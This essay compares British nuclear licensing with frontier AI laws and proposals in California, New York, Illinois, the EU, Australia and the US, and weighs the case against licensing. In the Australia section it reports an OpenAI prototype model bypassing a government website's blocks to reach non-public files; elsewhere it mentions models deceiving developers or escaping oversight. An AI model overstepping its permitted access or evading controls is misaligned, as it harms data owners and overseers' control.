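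For systems the ban doesn't cover, the bill's summary sets a threshold of 10^25 training operations, the same as in ControlAI's proposed training licence. Work above that level would pause immediately until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Any company that built or sold advanced AI would then need a charter from the department. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that companies would have to submit plans before developing a model and obtain final approval before releasing it. The scheme would therefore control both companies and models, though its supporters talk mostly about dangerous systems.

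Companies would have to give the head of the department complete access to their digital and physical infrastructure, including data centres, according to *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026). The department could also move the threshold as the technology advanced, and it would need to. *Certified Safe* reports that the computing power used in training had grown more than fourfold a year since 2017. At that rate, the largest training runs become ten times larger in about 20 months.

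Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and Reason notes that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. Employees could also be banned from the industry for ten years, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The sponsors compare the prison terms with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The proposed maximum is ten times the two-year maximum for operating a nuclear reactor without a licence in Great Britain.

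The bill isn't law and will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence and create Department*, reported that some employees of leading AI companies had endorsed the bill but that it was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats have since won control of the next Congress, though Wilkins thinks it unclear whether the party's moderates will support the bill. President Trump, who has resisted calls for more oversight, could also veto it. Casar has suggested a "skinny bill" covering only AI that designs and builds better AI, which he thinks might attract some Republicans.

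### Two companies and two kinds of permission

Suppose one AI developer, Alder, has good security, experienced staff and a habit of reporting its mistakes, but its new model can guide an untrained person through making a dangerous pathogen. A rival, Birch, has poor security and managers who ignore warnings, but its new model has passed every required test.

An inspector who looked only at the organisation would be happy with Alder. The public would then depend on Alder to discover the danger and hold the model back. A well-run company is more likely to do so, but it can still miss something or, after spending a billion dollars on training, persuade itself that its safeguards are good enough. Under a model-by-model scheme, the regulator could refuse permission whatever it thought of the company. But if the requirements didn't include a suitable biology test, Alder's model would get through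 both schemes.

Birch would get its permit, but later a thief might copy the weights, an engineer might weaken a safeguard to make the model faster, or staff might start using an untested version internally. The continuing duties in *Certified Safe* would cover some of this for the approved model, but not for Birch's smaller models below the threshold, and they would do little about the managers who ignore warnings. If developers themselves needed a licence, the regulator could deal with those managers directly by refusing Birch a licence or demanding changes before its next training run.

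Birch's test results are also less trustworthy than Alder's. In approval regulation the applicant usually produces much of the evidence, and a badly run company may test carelessly or leave out awkward findings. This is why the FDA inspects clinical trial sites and factories as well as reading the results. So even a regulator that approves only products ends up judging organisations.

The two forms of permission also give the regulator different remedies. The regulator could stop Alder's dangerous model by refusing it a permit, without closing a company that is otherwise safe. Revoking Alder's licence would be a heavy response to a single bad model. With Birch, the regulator could refuse one model after another without fixing the reason they were unsafe.

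### How nuclear regulation uses both

British nuclear regulators assess both the operator and the reactor. A reactor designer can submit a design for generic design assessment, which is voluntary, before anyone has chosen a site or an operator. ONR examines the design's safety and security, the environmental regulators examine its environmental effects, and a successful design receives a Design Acceptance Confirmation from ONR. The confirmation doesn't allow anyone to build the reactor, because an operator still needs a site licence and ONR's later consents.

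Either approval can be granted without the other. In 2017 ONR accepted two designs, Westinghouse's AP1000 and Hitachi-GE's UK ABWR, but no operator has built either in Britain. Sizewell C will use essentially the same reactor as Hinkley Point C, a design ONR accepted in 2012, but unsettled questions about the company's shareholders and land still delayed its licence.

Accepting a design once saves work later, because several sites can use the same assessment. ONR also offers different routes to a licence depending on how mature the design is and whether regulators abroad have already assessed or certified it. An AI regulator could likewise accept another country's tests of a model while making its own judgement of the company that runs it.

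The timescale would be much harder to copy. The assessment of the Hinkley Point C design began in 2007 and took about five years. That is reasonable for a reactor that should run for 60 years, but few AI models stay at the frontier for even one year. A regulator that approved models individually would have to work in weeks or months, and it could do that more safely if it already knew the company well.

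## The case for legal duties and disclosure without a licence

Three American states have passed frontier AI laws that don't require developers to get permission first. A large developer must write, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and report serious incidents to the state. The state can fine developers that don't comply. British nuclear companies also write their own procedures and are then legally bound to follow them. People who prefer disclosure to licensing think most of the benefit comes from this legal duty, and that a government can impose it without deciding in advance whether a company or its next model is safe enough.

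### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the first of these laws, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Its text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), covers any "frontier developer", meaning one that has trained or started training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

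A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The framework must explain how the developer assesses whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what it does if the model could, and how it protects unreleased weights from theft. It must also cover the developer's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets round human oversight. The developer must review the framework every year. Within 30 days of making a material change, it must publish the new version with a justification.

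The Act defines a catastrophe narrowly. A single incident qualifies only if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped the control of its developer or user.

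The developer must also publish a transparency report on each new or substantially modified model no later than when it deploys the model. A large developer's report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A large developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

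Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The Act protects employees who work on these risks and report dangers, and large developers must give them an anonymous way to report inside the company. The attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation, including for failing to follow its own framework.

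That last rule brings SB 53 close to the nuclear formula, "make and implement adequate arrangements", but the California law has no equivalent of "adequate". A company complies if it covers every listed topic with weak commitments and keeps them. A cautious lawyer might advise it to promise less, because the state can fine it for breaking a commitment but not for making a modest one. ONR can reject a weak procedure and prevent a licensee from changing a good one without permission, whereas a Californian developer can weaken its framework if it publishes its reasons.

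### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act in June 2025, before California's law was finished. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that the amendments replaced much of the Act's text with language from California's law. They also dropped a test that would have limited the Act to models with computing costs above $100 million.

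The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to the same large developers as California's law. They will have to publish similar documents but report incidents faster. PolicyRisk, which tracks legislation, puts the deadline at 72 hours after the developer determines, or reasonably believes, that an incident has occurred, with the same 24-hour rule for imminent danger. Hochul's office put the maximum fine at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Paypers, a trade publication, reported in November 2026 that New York had opened registration for large developers. Developers identify themselves to the state when they register, but the state doesn't assess whether they are fit to develop AI.

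Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. It requires the same kinds of framework and transparency report. Developers must report critical incidents to the state's emergency agency and attorney general within 72 hours, according to Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the main addition is that large developers must hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. The duties on disclosure to the state and on whistleblowers begin on 1 January 2027, and those on frameworks and audits begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* notes a separate penalty for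 repeat violations.

The audit addresses a weakness in the other two laws, under which outsiders mostly have to take the company's word that it is following its framework. An auditor who checks this does about half of an ONR inspector's job. The inspector also judges whether the procedures are good enough and acts on that judgment. An auditor can report that a framework is poor, but can't order the company to improve it.

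### The European code of practice

The European Union's AI Act puts legal duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose what it calls systemic risk. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, is one way to meet them. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still meet the Act's duties by other means.

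A company that signs the safety chapter writes a framework for assessing and reducing severe risks, much as in California. Before it puts a model on the market, it sends the Commission's AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report. The report must describe the company's evaluations and safeguards and justify its conclusion that the remaining risks are acceptable. Of the documents these regimes require, this report is the closest to a nuclear safety case, but unlike a nuclear operator, the company doesn't have to wait for the regulator to agree with its conclusion.

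The code's deadlines for reporting serious incidents range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. A company has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights, even if no one is hurt.

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require the company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. None of the three state laws relies on such a power. But this power concerns what companies offer on the European market, so it would be of little use against a dangerous training run or a model used only inside a company.

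### Australia's six duties

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI model researching public spending on medicines bypassed the blocks on an Australian government website. It reached non-public files on a portal for statistics from Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. The government said the model obtained no personal details. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said the data was aggregated and had since become public.

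The delay in reporting the breach caused at least as much anger as the breach itself. OpenAI didn't alert the government until September, when it wrote to a generic email inbox that officials check once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). The model was a prototype still in training, so rules that applied only from public release would not have covered it.

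On 10 November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced plans for a regulator and six duties on frontier AI companies operating in Australia. EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) sets them out. Companies would have to:

- keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment
- take responsibility for managing serious risks from their models
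- allow independent evaluations
- report incidents quickly
- publish safety and security frameworks
- comply with standards that the government updates as the technology changes

The regulator could impose "significant" penalties, but the government hasn't said how large they would be or when it will introduce the legislation. The sixth duty would go further than the American laws by letting the government raise the standard that a company's framework has to meet, though how much further depends on what the standards contain.

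The American laws may not have required OpenAI to report a breach like this one. California's definition of a critical safety incident has four parts. Three require actual harm, such as a loss of control that causes death or injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The model in June got round a website's blocks and hurt nobody, so unless it also deceived OpenAI, the incident probably falls outside all four. The same is true of the theft of a model's weights, until it injures or kills somebody. A shorter deadline doesn't help if the definition leaves the incident out, but a condition like LC 7 would cover it.

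Australia's government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a separate review of the breach. One was to consider compulsory reporting of misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents, which would cover a case like OpenAI's much better. Another was to examine a criminal offence of failing to prevent harm. Australia already has such an offence for foreign bribery. A company is guilty if someone working for it pays a bribe, unless it can prove it had adequate procedures to prevent it. An AI version could put the missing word "adequate" into law without a licence. A court would decide what "adequate" meant, but only after the harm had happened.

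### Ten gaps and a duty to prevent harm

Britain has no law of this kind for frontier AI, although it licenses its reactors thoroughly. Its AI Security Institute tests models with the companies' voluntary cooperation. In *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out that this cooperation doesn't guarantee early access to new models, disclosure of incidents, or any action when a company and the government disagree about a model's safety.

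Five of the ten gaps the committee identified concern information. The government has no legal right of access to models, nobody has to verify companies' safety claims independently, companies don't have to report incidents or produce evidence of safety before release, and whistleblowers have too little protection. Laws like those in California and Illinois would partly close most of these gaps.

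Disclosure alone would not close the other five gaps, even if a company published everything it knew about a model. Britain hasn't defined which harms and levels of risk are acceptable. Its controls on training, internal use and containment are too weak, and so are its safeguards for irreversible releases. People harmed by AI lack adequate redress, and the government has no power to restrict or halt deployment.

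The committee says Britain may need to combine five approaches, including a statutory duty on AI developers to prevent harm. No developer could meet that duty if it were taken literally, because people will always find some harmful use for a general-purpose model. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 avoids the same problem by requiring employers to do only what is "reasonably practicable", and nearly all the employers it covers have never held a safety licence.

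The law can impose safety duties on a dangerous activity, and let regulators stop it, without requiring a licence. In Britain, a large chemical works doesn't need anything like a nuclear site licence. But under the Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015, its operator must take all measures necessary to prevent major accidents and send the regulators a safety report. If the measures are seriously deficient, the regulators must prohibit operation.

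Another parliamentary committee had called for legislation two months earlier. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) recommends an AI bill and a new regulator, with bans on the most dangerous uses. It criticises the law for letting powerful developers pass liability to the businesses that deploy their systems, even though those businesses are often less able to prevent harm. The nuclear site licence rests on similar reasoning.

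### The regimes beside the nuclear licence

The table compares these regimes on four features of the British nuclear licence. Australia's entry reflects the November announcement, which further consultation may change.

| Regime | Company writes its own arrangements | Regulator can require approval of them | Company needs consent before proceeding | Regulator can stop the activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
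| British nuclear site licence | Yes, and they must be adequate | Yes, for any part ONR selects | Yes, at stages ONR selects | Yes |
| California, SB 53 | Yes, in public | No | No | No, it relies on fines |
| New York, RAISE Act | Yes, in public | No | No | No, it relies on fines |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Yes, in public, with a yearly audit | No | No | No, it relies on fines |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Yes, plus a report on each model | No | No, though the report is due before release | Partly: the Commission can have a model taken off the market |
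| Australia (proposed) | Yes, in public, and subject to government standards | Not in the announcement | Not in the announcement | Not in the announcement, which mentions penalties |
| Britain's present approach to frontier AI | Only voluntarily | No | No | No |

All the AI laws and proposals here have taken up self-written arrangements, and none of them requires consent.

### Why legislators stopped there

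California's legislature explained in the Act that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. Making the practice compulsory would therefore require little that the best companies weren't already doing. The legislators also wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but accepted that those companies' models might become dangerous later and need further legislation.

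Disclosure also produces the evidence a stricter law would need. California's emergency office must publish anonymised findings about critical incidents every year from 2027, and another department must recommend each year whether to update the Act's definitions. Legislators who don't yet know which precautions work can compare what companies have tried. Official approval based on today's immature tests might also reassure the public more than it should.

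Politics also shaped SB 53, which followed a stricter bill, SB 1047, that Newsom vetoed in 2024. Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act* notes that earlier proposals would have required third-party audits and a "kill switch" for certain AI, but the final law requires neither. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, Newsom presented the law as a blueprint for other states, and supporters saw it as a first step. They have been partly right so far, since Illinois revived the audit requirement about nine months later, though nobody has yet revived the kill switch requirement.

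### The first disaster

In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Oli Ritchie thinks early warning is only half of the solution. Ritchie compares the AI Security Institute to a very good fire alarm in a building that still needs sprinklers and fire exits. The institute can advise a developer to reduce a risk and warn ministers that one is coming, but it can't compel anybody to act.

Under California's SB 53, a developer can publish its transparency report on the day it releases the model, so officials may receive an alarming risk assessment only when the public receives the model. The maximum fine of $1 million is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company that the law counts as large. Victims could sue for much more, but no AI company could pay for the damage from a pandemic. Where accidents are frequent and small, a government can let the first few happen and learn from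 them, but that might not be possible with the catastrophes that SB 53 describes.

Defenders of disclosure can fairly answer part of this objection by pointing out that requiring consent prevents a disaster only if somebody recognises the danger in time. A regulator with poor tests would approve a dangerous model as readily as its developer would release it. Publication also lets outside scientists notice dangers that the regulator and developer have both missed.

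That answer doesn't cover cases where the danger is already known. In April 2026 Anthropic judged that its Mythos model was too good at hacking for general release, and gave selected organisations early access so that they could strengthen their defences. Ritchie objects that American executives made that decision. The British institute had examined the model, but the British government had no formal say in how Anthropic released it. If Anthropic had gone ahead with a general release, the government could only have asked it to reconsider, even with accurate findings from the institute.

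Ritchie wants compulsory testing before deployment, with a regulator to enforce it. Companies might then show the institute less, for fear that the regulator would use the information against them. Ritchie takes this risk seriously and proposes keeping the institute and the regulator separate and limiting what they can share. Voluntary cooperation has a similar weakness, because a company that learns of a new risk from the institute may find it harder to defend itself against a later negligence claim.

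A government could also keep the disclosure laws and add an emergency power to stop a company, as British law does for chemical plants. This would deal with many disagreements between officials and developers without making every developer wait. But the regulator would have to notice the danger, decide what to do and issue an order before the company acted, whereas a consent requirement keeps the work on hold until the regulator decides. The difference matters most when a company plans to publish a model's weights, because an order can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

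## The case against licensing, and what nuclear licensing has cost

A consent requirement also delays models that turn out to be safe. Critics of licensing think the delay would add little safety, because officials can't yet write good standards for AI or enforce them against everyone who can build it. They also expect the largest companies to gain most from the rules. Britain's nuclear industry offers some evidence about the costs. In November 2025 a review for the prime minister concluded that Britain had become the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear projects, and that regulation was central to the industry's decline.

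### Writing and enforcing a standard

*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence et al., 2024) considers whether the technology needed for disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing exists, and whether a government agency could run each scheme.

They found problems with all four. A disclosure law may require information that nobody can collect. A register may miss risky systems because its criteria don't track risk. Audits need an agreed standard. New York City, for example, twice delayed enforcing its law on bias audits of hiring software after receiving many comments and questions about what an audit required.

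Licensing is harder still because an official has to decide in advance. Car regulators can design a useful crash test because they know how cars crash. A general-purpose model has no fixed task, and its developer won't know most of its uses when training ends, so an official who approved it would be vouching for uses that nobody had yet listed. The agency's workload may also grow, since more small models will meet the criteria each year if they keep catching up with large ones. The agency must also decide which updates need a new licence.

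Guha and colleagues also think that some fears about AI call for regulating something other than AI. In a 2023 exercise at MIT, chatbots gave students advice on how to cause a pandemic. Guha and colleagues found similar pointers on Wikipedia, and suggested that governments instead consider rules for the laboratories that make DNA to order. The Wikipedia comparison is out of date, because it used the chatbots of 2023 and today's models are far more capable. The suggestion about laboratories is still good, and a government could follow it whether or not it licensed AI developers.

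Instead of licensing, they recommend compulsory incident reporting, independent audits and a public body to supervise the auditors. They oppose a single AI super-regulator, partly because at least eight American agencies already have powers over AI. But they acknowledge that these measures can overlap with licensing, since an audit works as a licence if the government must review it before a company may deploy a model.

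### Falling training costs

In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had already objected that nobody could enforce a licence. Malicious developers would ignore it. Governments could monitor data centres for large training runs, but that works only while dangerous models need a lot of computing power. Narayanan and Kapoor gave the example of Falcon, then one of the best open models, which took two months to train on 384 chips, and estimated that the training cost less than $1 million.

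They also noted that training an image classifier to a given standard became 44 times cheaper between 2012 and 2019. That means the cost halved about every 15 months. At the same rate, a model that costs $100 million to train would cost $1 million after eight or nine years. Narayanan and Kapoor thought a licence would gain a few years at most.

A delay of a few years could be worth having. When Anthropic held back Mythos, it hoped that a much shorter head start would let defenders repair their software. Also, while the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls over time, the newest models have become more expensive to train. A regulator could therefore keep monitoring the newest models for some time after losing control of older ones. Whether that is enough depends on how dangerous the older models are and whether anyone used the delay to prepare.

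Narayanan and Kapoor's other objection is that licensing would leave a few companies in control. If thousands of apps run on the same model, one security flaw affects them all. A job applicant rejected by one employer's software may find that every other employer uses the same software. A handful of companies would also decide what chatbots may say to most of the public.

These two objections are in tension, since a rule that nobody can enforce shouldn't do much to reduce competition. Both could be partly true if law-abiding small firms gave up while criminals and some foreign developers carried on. That would be the worst outcome for a licensing scheme, and it is more likely if the scheme covers cheap models as well as expensive ones.

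In November 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor set out a broader position with Rishi Bommasani, who also worked on the Guha paper. "The missing quadrant in responses to AI" calls AI transformative and predicts more rapid progress in its capabilities. But they expect its effects to arrive as fast as people and organisations change. They want governments to reform institutions, and they consider society's resilience the most neglected defence.

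### Incumbents, capture and lost time

Guha and colleagues argue that approval can keep out competitors, citing an estimate that bringing a new drug to market costs a median of $1.141 billion. That figure overstates the cost of approval because it also covers research, including failed trials. Developing frontier AI is also expensive without a licence. If compliance cost $10 million, it would add 1% to the cost of a billion-dollar training run, but it could bankrupt a start-up with only $20 million.

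A threshold can exempt start-ups, at least initially. As smaller models improve, the regulator will have to choose between exempting capable models and requiring small firms to get licenses. Tom Wheeler, in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers*, considers licensing especially inadequate if it covers only projects above a certain scale. Covering smaller projects would address his criticism but increase the burden on small firms.

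Capture means that an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. Guha and colleagues cite research linking lobbying by doctors to a higher chance that a state will license health occupations. Narayanan and Kapoor saw the AI companies' campaign for licences as a form of capture, which would let the companies dismiss critics as outsiders who lacked expertise. The companies' motives are a good reason to keep them from drafting the terms of a licence, but don't determine whether a licence would reduce risk.

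Licensing could also take time away from safety research. The essay *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* imagines a safety researcher who notices something worrying in a new model. Her manager tells her to get back to making it pass the official checks, which everybody in the company knows are out of date. This failure is plausible, but a company would be less exposed to it under the British formula, because it could rewrite its own procedures without waiting for new legislation, except for any part that the regulator had approved and locked.

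Outside researchers could lose access as well. Guha and colleagues give the example of OSS-Fuzz, which scans open-source software for flaws and had found more than 30,000 problems by 2023. They fear that strict rules would stop academics and volunteers from examining AI models in the same way. This would happen if a licence restricted who could hold the weights, but not necessarily if it applied only to the developer.

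### Free speech and the powers of Congress

An American licensing requirement could also be challenged under the First Amendment, which protects speech. A developer could argue that publishing a model is speech and that requiring a licence first is a prior restraint, a rule that stops people from speaking until an official agrees. Judges are especially suspicious of prior restraints.

Mark and Scher conclude in *Governing AI R&D* (2025) that approval regulation would probably survive a First Amendment challenge. They think the amendment is likely to protect the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. They rely partly on *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State*, a 1990s case about a mathematician who needed a government licence to publish encryption software. A district court agreed with Bernstein that software could be speech. According to Mark and Scher, the appeal court did not extend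 this to object code, the version a computer runs, because object code communicates with a machine rather than with people. Weights look more like object code, since people can run them but can't read them. The case set no binding precedent, so the question is open.

A court might still decide that a model is speech, but Mark and Scher expect it would even then allow approval regulation as an administrative prior restraint with enough procedural safeguards. In *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 film censorship case, the Supreme Court described such safeguards, including a quick decision and prompt review by a judge. A hold point with no deadline would be harder to defend under that test, so an American regulator might need stricter time limits than ONR has.

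Mark and Scher also consider classifying AI research as secret, which would be much harder for the government. It would have to convince a court that publication threatened direct, immediate and irreparable harm.

Congress would also have to create the licence itself. Under what lawyers call the major questions doctrine, an agency can't claim powers of great economic and political importance without clear authority from Congress, so an existing agency couldn't stretch an old statute to cover frontier AI. (The executive order of June 2026 doesn't attempt this and, as a Hoover Institution paper notes, it forbids anyone to read it as authorising compulsory licensing.)

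A new statute would need careful drafting. Since the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision in 2024, American judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law. If Congress required "adequate arrangements" without making clear who decides what is adequate, a court might decide. Mark and Scher also advise regulators to specify when a developer becomes entitled to build a model, because taking away an entitlement requires a fair procedure.

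Mark and Scher regard speed as the largest obstacle to approval regulation. A federal agency must normally publish a draft rule, invite comments and respond to them before the rule takes effect, and by then the models may have changed. This delay is a stronger objection to detailed rules than to procedures that companies write themselves.

### The 2025 review of nuclear regulation

In *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, the economist John Fingleton, who led the government's Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, describes the industry's safety record as excellent and its regulators as widely trusted (Fingleton, 2025). But he argues that safety now costs far more than it should. He blames overlapping regulators with nobody in charge, decisions out of proportion to the risk, laws that put process before results, indecisive ministries, and an industry so close to a monopoly that it has little reason to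 save money.

The clearest example is radiation. ONR starts from official guidance that a one-in-a-million risk of death each year is broadly acceptable for a member of the public. It then assumes, as regulators in most countries do, that the risk of fatal cancer rises in a straight line with dose, by 5% per sievert. Dividing one in a million by 5% per sievert gives 0.02 millisieverts (mSv) a year. The legal limit, 1 mSv a year, is 50 times higher. The average person in Britain receives about 2.7 mSv a year, almost all of it from nature and medicine, and a transatlantic flight adds about 0.08 mSv.

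ONR's inspectors are supposed to stop asking for improvements once the dose is down to 0.02 mSv, but Fingleton found that both companies and regulators treat that figure as a target to reach. In 2006, ONR's predecessor, the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, also lowered the dose targets for everyone because companies had cut doses further than required and brought down the industry average, although estimates of the danger had hardly changed.

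Standards of good practice can become stricter in the same way. When Hitachi-GE submitted its reactor design for assessment, some inspectors objected to how high it lifted spent fuel, citing a 30-centimetre limit at Sizewell B, a different type of reactor. One alternative would have needed a ramp 230 metres long. ONR eventually accepted the original design, after an argument that took considerable time and money.

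Companies rarely resist such demands, because arguing takes longer than complying and they fear that it would harm their reputation. One told the taskforce that it had rejected a cheaper modular construction method partly because it expected the regulator to object, but the regulator said nobody had asked. When the Atomic Weapons Establishment contested the earthquake protection demanded for a new facility, it saved about £94 million and nine months.

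Fingleton's most useful finding for the AI debate is that nuclear licensees seldom use the freedom their licences give them. The requirement to "make and implement adequate arrangements" should let them treat ordinary hazards, such as lifting equipment, by ordinary industrial standards, but they often apply nuclear standards to anything on the site. So a licence can leave the method to the company and still produce rigid, expensive procedures.

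These examples deserve some caution. The taskforce published no references for its case studies so that people could speak openly, which makes the studies hard for outsiders to check. It also took the government's commitment to new nuclear power as given.

### The recommendations and ONR's response

Fingleton made 47 recommendations. The main structural one is to create a Commission for Nuclear Regulation with five full-time members, chaired by the Chief Nuclear Inspector. It would make the final decision on major questions of safety, planning and the environment. Until Parliament creates it, one regulator, normally ONR, would lead on each large project.

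Fingleton wants ministers, rather than regulators, to define how much nuclear risk is tolerable. ONR would then presume that a company had done enough once a risk was broadly acceptable, unless there were strong reasons to think otherwise. A test of whether each precaution is proportionate to the risk would replace the current legal test of gross disproportion. Fingleton also wants shorter safety cases, and staff inside ONR whose job is to challenge colleagues' excessive caution.

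According to the UK Government's response, the Chancellor accepted the principle of all the recommendations. In a ministerial statement on the UK Parliament website, the government said it aims to complete them by the end of 2027, if legislation allows, and promised interim guidance so that Sizewell C and the small-reactor programme can benefit sooner.

ONR has cooperated. *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing* (August 2026), an analysis by the barristers' chambers 39 Essex Chambers, reports that ONR has started work on the lead-regulator model and begun to revise its guidance on licensing and technical assessment. ONR also consulted on new safety assessment principles, the main guide its inspectors use, and planned to publish the final version in December 2026. 39 Essex Chambers doubts that any of the changes by August amounted to the "radical reset" Fingleton wanted.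 The larger changes still to come may go further, and risks that would once have stopped a licence application could become acceptable.

### Which costs belong to the licence

The price of a British reactor alone doesn't make the case against AI licensing. The table lists the main sources of cost, with an assessment of whether an AI developer would face anything similar.

| Source of cost | Nuclear example | Likely equivalent under an AI licence |
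|---|---|---|
| Safety regulation by ONR | Dose targets, long safety cases, disputes over reactor designs | Yes, through test standards and safety documents |
| Overlap with other regulators | A second asbestos licence at Winfrith, a site under decommissioning | Yes, if developers answer to several agencies |
| Planning and environmental law | Habitat studies and separate planning approval for each station | For data centres, but not for models |
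| Choices by government and industry | Few repeat orders of the same design; weak incentives to cut costs | Partly; developers compete more |
| Finance and construction | Interest on borrowed money during delays | Much less, though delay costs revenue |

At Winfrith, a change of regulators led to the withdrawal of an approved plan for removing asbestos. The company had to get its own asbestos licence even though its contractor already held one. Work stopped for a year, at a cost of about £8.5 million, although the work hadn't changed and no condition of the nuclear site licence caused the delay.

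Interest charges make it harder to work out how much of a project's cost is due to licensing. Suppose a company has borrowed £10 billion at 7% to build a power station. Each year of delay costs it £700 million in interest, whether ONR, a planning dispute or a late supplier caused the delay. Some delays that seem to be due to licensing have other causes. Sizewell C waited a long time for its licence because of issues with shareholders and land. Hinkley Point C's first safety-related concrete was poured more than four years after the site was licensed, but EDF and the government did not sign the contract to build the station until September 2016.

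Fingleton also notes that in 1965 Britain had more nuclear power stations than the United States, the Soviet Union and France combined. Britain already licensed them. The review attributes the decline from the 1970s to technical problems with reactor designs, changing political priorities, and North Sea oil and gas. This history suggests that requiring a licence does not in itself prevent construction. But safety standards were much lower in 1965, so it doesn't show whether the way ONR now applies the licence does. Policy Exchange's *Realising the Fingleton Review* warns that better regulation may not get power stations built unless other parts of the system improve.

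### Safety rules and the power demand of AI

In *Fission for Algorithms*, a report for the AI Now Institute, Guerra and Khlaaf (2025) argue that the movement to loosen nuclear rules is dangerous. AI companies want five to 50 gigawatts of extra power by 2028, but a large conventional reactor supplies about one gigawatt and often takes ten to 20 years to develop. They argue that this mismatch has led governments and companies to attack safety rules, when the real obstacle is that nobody can build reactors that fast.

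They object in particular to attacks on the linear no-threshold model of radiation risk and on the principle of keeping doses as low as reasonably achievable. They think critics have no well-tested replacement for either. They also warn that governments are citing an AI arms race to justify reducing regulators' independence, and that AI companies have begun investing in the nuclear firms that would supply them.

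Guerra and Khlaaf wrote before Fingleton's final report appeared, so they don't answer it directly. Their concern about motives has some basis in Britain, since Fingleton lists AI data centres among the reasons for reform. Their criticism of the science applies less well, because Fingleton records doubts about the straight-line model at very low doses but doesn't propose abandoning it. ONR could also raise its 0.02 mSv target several times over and stay far below the legal limit.

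The deeper disagreement is about who should decide how much risk is acceptable. Guerra and Khlaaf, drawing on the risk analyst Chauncey Starr, hold that the acceptable level depends on public values as well as science. Fingleton agrees, and therefore gives the decision to ministers. But ministers who have promised cheap power and an AI boom have a reason to accept too much risk. An AI regulator could come under the same pressure from a government that wanted its own companies to beat foreign competitors.

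Guerra and Khlaaf also criticise plans to have language models write nuclear licensing documents. A safety case is useful because writing it makes engineers work out why their plant is safe, and a company that generates the text may skip that work. AI developers would face the same temptation if a licence required long documents, and they own the tools to generate them.

### Predicting the cost of an AI licence

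An AI regulator's standards would probably ratchet upwards, as Britain's nuclear standards did. If one developer runs an extra month of tests, an inspector may ask its rivals why they haven't, and soon all of them run the tests whether or not they find anything. A law could limit this by setting a level of risk below which the regulator must justify any further demand. But AI safety has no unit of measurement like the one that makes such a limit possible for radiation, so the regulator would have to judge when to stop asking for more. It might need internal challengers of the kind Fingleton proposes for ONR.

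AI companies may not share nuclear companies' habit of complying with every request from inspectors. Nuclear companies have few competitors and can often pass costs on to taxpayers or customers. An AI company racing to release a model has a strong reason to argue with an inspector, and more reason to skip an important precaution. Weak enforcement might therefore be a more likely problem than excessive caution.

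Delay would also affect AI developers differently. It would not hold up construction, as it does at a nuclear site, but each week could take up a larger share of the product's life. If a consent took ONR's usual three months, a model might spend a quarter of its time at the frontier waiting for one decision.

The nuclear record is least useful for judging the benefits of licensing. Nobody can count the accidents that British licensing prevented, and one would expect an excellent safety record whether the precautions were necessary or went well beyond what was needed.

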